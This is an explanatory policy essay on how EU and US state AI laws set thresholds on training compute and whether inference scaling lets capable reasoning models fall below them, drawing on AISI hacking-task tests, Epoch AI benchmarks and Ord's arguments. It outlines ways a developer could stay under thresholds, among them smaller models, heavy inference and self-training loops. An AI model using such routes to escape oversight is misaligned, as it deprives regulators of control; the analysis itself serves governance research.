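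California's threshold is slow to update because the department can only recommend a new number or measure, which the legislature must then adopt. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced this power with the yearly report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York and Illinois also provide for yearly reports with recommended changes, though neither sets criteria for the definitions. New York's new office can make rules to implement the state's law, which might let it explain how to count reinforcement learning, but the number is set in the statute.

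A separate set of proposals comes closer to measuring inference. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts he had convened that autumn. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that one recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. When agents design experiments and write training code, much of that compute is inference, and SB 53 doesn't clearly count it towards the next model's training. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The disclosure proposal concerns compute used inside the company and would not create a threshold based on customers'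 use.

### Compared with the EU rule

The state laws and the AI Act count training compute and exclude inference for users after release. Both add later training to the original run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. They differ in which uses of inference they name. The Act's recital names synthetic data generation, and reinforcement learning counts only by interpretation. The state laws name reinforcement learning but leave unclear whether generating synthetic data counts. If a frozen model of the same size wrote the 40 trillion tokens in the earlier example, and the developer kept them private, the Commission would count the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate them. An American developer could argue that this compute doesn't count, which would keep the total below 10^26.

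The higher American threshold matters more for most models. The reasoning model in the EU example, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold, but it would take about nine times that much compute to reach the American one.

The EU threshold is also only a presumption, which a provider can contest, and the Commission can designate models below it. The state definitions allow neither, so they classify a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model but not an excellent one trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

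## How much capability does extra inference compute buy?

The EU and American rules leave out compute used after a model's release. How much this omission matters depends on how much a finished model improves with more compute. On programming problems and hacking exercises, where the model can test its work, more compute can let it solve tasks it would otherwise fail. On some other tasks, hundreds of times as much compute improves results by almost nothing.

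### Four ways to use more compute

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Each extra token lets it do more computation on the problem and store partial results. It can split the problem into parts, and go back when it notices a mistake. An agent does the same over many turns, and also sees what its tools return. The main obstacle is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Testers work around this limit with "compaction", in which the model replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary and continues.

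A developer can also run the model many times on the same question and keep one answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give over 99%. If the model's chance of success is zero, more attempts don't help. In a small example from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight in total because it didn't solve the same six each time. The developer also needs a way to pick out the right answer. If the answer is a computer program, the developer may be able to test it. Otherwise the developer can take a majority vote, which fails when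 the most common answer is wrong, or have a model score the candidates.

Search scores partial work instead of finished answers. The system proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, extends the best and drops the rest. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo did this in 2016, with one network that proposed moves and another that scored the resulting positions. For a language model, a step might be a line of a proof. Search can save compute by abandoning bad attempts early, but it depends on accurate scores.

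Finally, several agents can work on a task in parallel. One copy of the model divides up the job, gives the parts to other copies and combines their results. Unlike repeated samples, these agents do different work and can share what they find. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* reports that OpenAI stressed this ability when it demonstrated its Astra models to politicians. But more agents don't guarantee better results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an agent able to delegate to subagents did no better than a basic one on a related set of open mathematical conjectures.

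### Reading the curves

Researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of compute, so that each equal step along the axis multiplies the compute by the same factor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that this gives roughly a straight line for its hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

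score ≈ a + b × log10(compute)

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. It gains 25 percentage points from a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. So a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic token axis means that each extra token adds less to the success rate than the one before.

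Part of the explanation is that tasks differ in length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. That number rose roughly in line with how long a skilled human would take. A larger token budget therefore lets models complete longer tasks, and if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the budget adds a similar number of tasks.

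A plateau is the part of the curve where more compute barely improves performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), treats a curve as flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in compute, measured over the last doubling of the budget. A curve can flatten because the model lacks necessary knowledge or has already solved nearly everything, or because the test cuts it off too early. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the oldest model tested levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one. A plateau therefore applies only to a particular model, test and way of using compute, and it may disappear if any of these changes.

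The curves can also overstate the models' capability. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as correct from the moment it produces a correct answer, so the curve cannot fall if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most of the benchmarks.

### The exchange rate with training compute

If a small model with a lot of inference can match a larger one, then inference can replace some training. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) made an early attempt to work out how much, relative to models such as GPT-4. They studied five techniques, including repeated sampling and tree search, and expected the rate of substitution to depend on the task.

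| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the last of these rates only in programming and formal mathematics. They also thought that combined techniques would usually save less than the sum of their separate savings, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

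The rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute can change as a system improves. Villalobos and Atkinson trained agents of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how far they searched. Among weak players, about 40 times as much search made up for a tenfold cut in training. As the agents approached perfect play, the range over which search and training could replace each other shrank to zero.

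In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) turned these findings into a rule of thumb: using ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, though gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two uses of compute on mathematics problems. Where a small model already had some chance of success, extra inference could make it outperform a model 14 times its size for the same total compute. On the hardest problems, additional training was more effective.

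The 2023 and 2024 studies came before o1, so they cannot show how well models trained to reason use extra tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the top scores of models with different amounts of training on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

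Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either number fits the 2023 estimate for most language tasks. However, these figures compare tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If the models with a tenth of the training compute have about a third of the parameters, which is typical when developers scale size and data together, the factor in FLOP is closer to five than to 14. The models also differ in age and design, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

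The same analysis found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, in every half-year period it covered. Newer models started from higher scores and could usually use more tokens before they stopped improving, but their gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. More training helped at every inference budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b, scored higher on all the benchmarks. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more per token on another test.

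### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Ruiloba Portilla also repeats a claim that reasoning models achieved a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain", meaning that an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match them. The claim comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which covers three benchmarks: the hardest level of MATH (a set of high-school competition problems), a mock AIME mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond.

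Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found the training compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score. It divided this by the training compute of the corresponding ordinary model to get the gain. For o1 on its high setting, compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was a factor of about nine. Across the pairs of models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

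Only part of this gain came from using more compute per question. To separate the parts, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The reasoning training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. Because the two effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a roughly threefold gain from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so on these tests that much extra inference was equivalent to about three times the training compute, which is near the bottom of Ord's range.

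The estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI had few data points and had to assume that 3.7 Sonnet was essentially 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The curve also leaves out other improvements in training methods, which could make the gain look smaller than it was. The tests cover the kind of task that reasoning models do best, so the estimate is a poor guide to tasks outside science and mathematics.

### Cyber tasks at different budgets

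AISI's hacking tests give a more direct measurement, because the same model attempts the same tasks with different amounts of compute. For its March 2026 study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations. Both selected tasks from their private collections and tested models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction so that the agent could keep working, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

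Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and the newer models made better use of them. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. For the model in the bug-hunt example, 50 million tokens would take about a millionth of its training compute.

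AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that a model completes 80% of the time. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

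The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task in this collection, which AISI has said takes a human 12 hours. Two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks are too easy to show what a larger budget adds for those models. The longer network simulation is a better test because it would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tried completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

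### The same experiment in other fields

McFadyen and colleagues extended the comparison beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same simple agent software. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the software reported whether each submitted answer was correct, or gave a partial score on the medical test. In the other five, it reported only that it had saved the answer.

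The table compares the budget that testers typically allow with the much larger one used in the study. Where the typical budget is a range, the table uses the upper end. The last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
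| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose little in total, but for different reasons. The TerminalBench budget rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and most of the curves were close to flat. HealthBench scores barely changed, although the models had over 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

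How a model used its tokens also mattered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single attempt with 5 million tokens succeeded 42% of the time, while ten attempts with 500,000 tokens each produced at least one correct answer 61% of the time. On FrontierMath, the same split improved results by only 3 percentage points on average and slightly lowered them for three of the newer models. Those problems need long stretches of connected work, and a short attempt may run out of tokens before making useful progress.

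Feedback also made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. The lower number is more realistic for users who ask questions like these, because they usually don't know the answer and so can't give that feedback.

### Open problems and large bills

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Unlike the problems in most benchmarks, these were all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

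GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. One cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for a total of over $220,000. The benchmark run had cost about $20,000, so roughly eleven times the spending produced three more solutions. The successful attempts at those three problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so none would have fitted within the original $300 limit. This suggests the larger budgets helped, but the software and the number of attempts changed too. Epoch AI doesn't count these results towards Astra's score, which remains 3%.

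The repeated attempts also show how much luck was involved. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the two problems it had solved in the benchmark run, but in only four of ten attempts at the other three. It tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each, without success.

The Lean requirement makes the cost figures harder to interpret, because a model may find a proof and then use up its budget translating it into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so models should be able to do more within a $300 limit a year from now.

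By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, up from five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that developers often don't disclose how many attempts such results took or what they cost. Without those numbers, it's impossible to tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.

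### When the software changes as well

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how easily someone could overestimate the effect of compute. The test gives a model unfamiliar interactive puzzles that it has to work out for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, gives it tools and manages its memory. The harness used for the higher score had features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

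As noze's *GPT-6 Astra* says, a score that changes this much with the adapter measures the complete system, not the model alone. Better memory might let Astra use more tokens productively or finish with fewer, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure the effect of extra compute. To measure that effect, a tester has to keep the model, tools and harness the same and change only the compute budget, as AISI did.

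### Where extra inference helps

Extra inference helps most when the model can check its work. A coding agent can run its code, for example, and a model writing a Lean proof can run the proof checker. According to Ord, extra inference is also especially useful for tasks that require methodical reasoning or take people a long time. Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference compute to be a worse substitute for training compute on tasks that require specific factual knowledge, since a model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out by reasoning longer.

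Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models showed little improvement on GeoBench, in which a model guesses the location of a photograph, and on a creative writing test. The 10% figure probably understates how common tasks that gain little from reasoning are, because benchmark designers prefer questions whose answers are easy to mark.

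HealthBench is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues think the models may have lacked medical knowledge, but they also suspect problems with the agent software and the AI model that graded the answers. Hacking is a much clearer case because an agent that tries an exploit learns within seconds whether it worked, and can use the rest of its budget to try another.

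## Do reasoning models escape thresholds set on training compute?

A reasoning model escapes a training-compute threshold if it is as capable as the models lawmakers wanted to cover but used too little compute in training to reach the threshold. A few models have probably done this already, and each used at least about a third of the compute needed to reach the threshold it missed. Whether many more will follow depends on how much long reasoning can improve a small model and whether developers keep increasing training compute.

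### Ord's argument

In February 2025, Ord made the best-known argument that additional inference undermines thresholds set on training compute. His argument has two parts, one for inference that developers use when they deploy a model and one for inference they use while training it.

If the inference compute goes into deployment, pre-trained models stay at about their present size and progress comes from spending more compute on each task, so training compute stops tracking capability. In Ord's example, someone takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, and gets the performance of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with a hundred times the threshold. The example relies on Ord's rule of thumb that ten times the inference compute is worth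 3 to 10 times the training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference would therefore multiply effective training compute by about 80 to 10,000, and the example assumes 1,000.

Ord expects this to happen first on a small number of important tasks, because almost nobody can afford 10,000 times the inference on everything. As a possible existing example, he suggests OpenAI's deep research, an agent built on the o3 model that searches the web and writes reports. He says it "may well exceed" a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically falling below that figure, but this is a guess, since he gives no compute estimate for it.

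*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), an essay from the same month, similarly warns that a shift to reasoning threatens rules that treat the scale of pre-training as the bottleneck. Ansari uses a more modest example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP stands in for one trained with 10^26. He also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a frontier-level model below a threshold: using heavy inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

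The effects are less clear if developers use inference during training instead. For example, a reasoning model could write high-quality proofs and programs for the next model's pre-training. Ord thinks this would mainly let pre-training grow again, in which case thresholds would work much as before.

A more dramatic possibility is to repeat the loop of amplification and imitation many times, as AlphaGo Zero did with rounds of 25,000 games. After 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055, about professional level. The network had therefore learned much of the ability that search first provided, but search during play still added over 2,000 points. A language model could likewise benefit from inference both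 during training and when it is used.

A loop like this wouldn't escape the EU's count, which includes inference during training. Ord worries that oversight begins only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company could improve a model enormously in private. He overstates this a little for models on their way to market, since the Commission expects developers to report those before the main training run. His concern applies better to models that a company keeps for itself, though the American state laws at least require large developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments for these. It is also unclear whether the loop works for language models. In his October 2025 report, Ord says that the lack of any known success "should give pause".

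### From "derail" to "potentially undermine"

Ord softened his conclusion during 2025. In February, he wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by training thresholds. In October, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on those thresholds. He also changed the heading of the relevant passage from "Breaking the strategy" to "Complicate the strategy".

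The example of the 10^24 model is in both versions, as is the remark about deep research. What changed is mostly what follows them. The February essay ends its discussion by calling inference at deployment "a big challenge" for compute thresholds. The October report says that the weaker link between training compute and capability doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the thresholds, and gives three reasons:

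- models trained with a lot of compute benefit from extra inference too
- the most capable models will probably still be ones that rely on large amounts of compute
- the techniques for using more inference run into plateaus.

The last of these was already in the February essay, but there Ord stressed how quickly developers were pushing the plateaus back. The first is the most important addition. Ord's 10^24 example compares a small model that reasons at great length with a large one that doesn't. If the large model can also reason at length, it becomes the more capable one again, and a threshold can still identify the leading models even though it no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability.

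The October report also adds advice that regulators assess models with realistic amounts of inference. It notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute. It drops a passage arguing that a threshold that included deployment would regulate the use of a model rather than the model itself.

Ord doesn't explain the new wording. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the report and says its technical reports receive extensive feedback, so reviewers may have questioned the earlier wording. The facts had also changed. In February he imagined pre-trained models stuck at about the level of GPT-4, and by October he had changed this to GPT-5.

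In May 2025, between the two versions, Ord discussed the problem for pre-training thresholds in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said, "I personally don't think it's possible to overcome it", though he allowed that someone might find a creative solution. He was more hopeful about other kinds of compute governance, such as knowing where the chips are and making cloud companies check their customers. His position on thresholds was still close to his February one, and he clearly softened it only later.

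### How far can inference lift a small model?

The most detailed reply to Ord is by Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote it in August 2026 during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The reply doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views, but it defends MIRI's thresholds, which are much lower than those in current law. The team's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and ban post-training above 10^23.

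Ruiloba Portilla accepts that inference can replace some training but argues that there are limits, because gains plateau and better-trained models stay ahead at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that these findings "slightly undermine" Ord's example of a 10^24 model performing like a 10^27 one.

Ruiloba Portilla's and Ord's estimates are closer than they first appear. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 25 times the inference compute for each tenfold saving in training compute, a developer would need about 16,000 times the inference compute to cut training compute by a factor of 1,000, close to the 10,000 in Ord's example. Using the factor of 14 from the token counts instead of 25 gives roughly 3,000. They mainly disagree about whether one model can keep improving over such a wide range of inference compute.

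Neither has shown what happens there. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini in a demonstration on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle test on which Astra later did well. He told 80,000 Hours that o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica on one puzzle, which a person would solve for less than $5. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison mixes the effects of inference and better training.

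Ruiloba Portilla's data have the opposite weakness, because most of the token budgets are small. The token counts are totals for a whole benchmark. The less-trained models needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, so they used about 8,000 tokens per question if the testers asked each question once. By comparison, AISI found that success on its hacking tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which Ruiloba Portilla suggests for further work. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, with errors large enough to change the exchange rate.

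These plateaus are therefore good evidence about ordinary reasoning on exam questions, but weaker evidence about an agent that can test its work for days. Ruiloba Portilla recommends that anyone setting a threshold allow for the jump in ability that inference may bring.

### Inference that ends up in training

Ruiloba Portilla takes Ord's other possibility more seriously. Training models on huge amounts of machine-written reasoning requires cheap inference, and inference is getting cheaper quickly. The median estimate is that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 73 a year. This number is very uncertain. Weighting the same data by their precision gives a factor of 32,000, which drops to 27 when one outlying group is left out.

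Developers are also building smaller models and training them on more text. For a given amount of training compute, one model size gives the lowest prediction error, and models have been shrinking relative to that size by about 40% a year. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for a self-improvement loop are in place, though no one can tell from public data whether any company is running one.

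Using a smaller model can help a developer stay under a threshold. If a developer halves a model's active parameters and doubles the training text, the 6PD figure stays the same, but each token the model writes takes half as many operations, so the developer can generate twice as many practice attempts before reaching the threshold. Lower prices don't help by themselves, because the law counts operations rather than dollars.

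In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues divide the problem as Ord does. They accept that inference techniques may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities. They would count only the inference built into training, but add that combining training and downstream inference in one threshold could still be useful "depending on the context". They also respond to the computer scientist Sara Hooker's broader objection that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Their answer is again that the Commission can designate such models, so they expect some capable models to fall below the threshold.

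### Where actual models fall

Training-compute thresholds would be easier to defend if the leading reasoning models all exceeded them anyway. Ruiloba Portilla doesn't make this argument, and public estimates only partly support it.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, collects training compute figures for several models. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is also the source of the figures Ruiloba Portilla uses for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download.

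The other rows are rough calculations. Post-training took about 20% of R1's compute budget, which puts R1's total at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ord told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4. His October report puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP and says that pre-training reportedly took about the same amount.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of US state threshold |
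| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | about 4 × 10^24 | 40% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 6.6 × 10^25 | 660% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 2 × 10^26 | 2,100% | 210% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | about 2 × 10^26 | 2,000% | 200% |

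R1 is the clearest case of a reasoning model that escaped the EU threshold. When DeepSeek released it in January 2025, the company reported scores roughly level with those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. That put R1 close to the best models people could use, though OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger one, o3. Even if the 20% figure for post-training is well off, R1 stays below the threshold, because it would have needed another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what V3 took, to reach 10^25. The EU's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until that August. If they had applied in January, R1 would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and it would have been classified that way only if the Commission had designated it.

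R1 combined an efficient base model, training in reasoning, and long answers. Its scores don't separate the effects of these three, so they don't show that inference compute alone lets a model escape the threshold. DeepSeek was also unusually good at training strong models with little compute, and better training methods would weaken a fixed threshold even if no model ever reasoned at length.

GPT-5 raises the same problem for the American threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training it took a third less than 10^26 FLOP, so a model like it would not be a "frontier model" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. GPT-4.5, which is older and weaker at reasoning, would be one. Yet OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, as Ord recalls in the interview, and soon announced plans to withdraw it. The threshold therefore covers the wrong one of the two models. OpenAI would probably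 still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but its duty to publish a transparency report applies only to new frontier models. The estimate for GPT-5 is also uncertain, and the model would exceed the threshold if the true figure were just over one and a half times as high.

Grok 4 is evidence that training a model to reason can instead push it over a threshold. This training takes compute, and all of these laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total doubles, and a model that was just below a threshold will cross it.

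### Are training runs still growing?

A fixed threshold covers more reasoning models each year if developers keep increasing training compute. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Epoch AI figures Ord cites. By October 2025, he thought the rate had fallen but couldn't say by how much.

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimates in the table suggest it used about a third as much. So a company's newest model need not be the one trained with the most compute. Grok 4 shows that more compute for reinforcement learning can make up for slower growth in pre-training compute, but Ord adds that the extra compute doesn't seem to have improved the model much. If other developers get similar results, they will have less reason to use so much compute for reinforcement learning.

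The number of large models has kept rising. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass that mark within months. Far fewer models in the public record exceed 10^26 FLOP, though GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 probably do. There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Every leading model could therefore now be far above both thresholds, or some could be just under 10^26, as GPT-5 seems to have been.

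### Which models could be missed

The reasoning models most likely to escape are those trained with less than a factor of ten below a threshold. Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning improves performance on mathematics and science questions about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. If so, a reasoning model trained with over 10^24 FLOP can do as well on such questions as an ordinary model above the EU threshold of 10^25. R1 and gpt-oss-120b fall between these two figures. The equivalent range for the American laws is 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which includes GPT-5.

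How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, which now reason too. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP may outperform the ordinary models of 2023 and still be well behind the leaders, so a regulator trying to find the leaders can tolerate many such models below the threshold. These models are a serious gap if the aim is to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm, because the ability to help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid is no less dangerous when a better model exists. The gap widens as training methods improve.

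Models a hundred or more times below a threshold are much less likely to escape. On Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, cutting training compute by a factor of 100 takes about 600 times as much inference compute on every task, and many models will stop improving before that point. The exceptions are tasks where the model can easily check its attempts, such as programming and some kinds of hacking. Villalobos and Atkinson thought inference could replace a factor of 1,000 or more in training compute on these tasks. Ord notes that someone who wants to misuse a model may need it for only a few tasks, so a very high cost per task may not deter them. A small model anyone can download could be enough for that person, provided it has some chance of succeeding.

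## Could a threshold be set on the compute spent per task?

A law could place duties on anyone who lets a model use more than a set amount of compute on one task. No law does so yet. The threshold would have to be thousands of times lower than training thresholds, and its drafters would have to define a task, which is hard when an agent works for days.

### The case for one

The case for a per-task threshold rests on tests like AISI's, in which the same models solved more hacking tasks when they were allowed to use more tokens. Any description of what such a model can do therefore has to include its token limit.

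A company that wants its agent to work for ten hours instead of ten minutes has to change the compute budget, so it knows about the change before any customer does. A rule could require the company to test the model at the new budget before customers can use it. Ordinary chats use far less compute, so most users wouldn't notice the rule. The rule could also cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which fell below the EU's training threshold.

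Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest something similar as company policy, with additional review when a company deploys a model with extended reasoning. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, which would have to carry out such reviews.

### Declaring the budget and testing at it

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the most specific proposal for the EU. It starts from three gaps in current rules. "Threshold decoupling" means a developer can keep training compute below the legal threshold and make up the difference with inference. "Evaluation staleness" means testers examine a model at one fixed inference budget, so their results no longer describe it once someone deploys it with a larger budget. "Reasoning opacity" means outside auditors can't see closed models' hidden reasoning. Even visible reasoning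 doesn't reliably show what produced the answer.

The paper proposes three reforms:

- Providers would declare the maximum reasoning budget per call that customers can set, and back this up with signed technical specifications and logs fit for an audit.
- Testers would run evaluations for dangerous capabilities at that maximum.
- For high-risk applications, providers would log the model's full reasoning and give auditors access on request.

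Caparelli Piochi proposes writing these into technical annexes to the EU's code of practice, and argues that none depends on a research breakthrough. None is a threshold, since the paper names no amount of compute at which duties begin. But a regulator who wanted to set one would first need the declared budget.

The weak point is that providers would declare a budget per call, while an agent can make hundreds of calls on a single task, according to the paper itself. A provider could truthfully declare a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call while its agent makes 500 calls and uses 50 million tokens on one task. A test of one call at the declared maximum would miss most of what the agent can do, so the declaration should cover the whole task.

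The paper also says that an agent's total inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute. This can be true of all the agents running on a model over several months, but not of a single task of 50 million tokens, which takes only 10^19 FLOP even on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The paper puts R1's training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 350,000 times as much.

### A limit on speed

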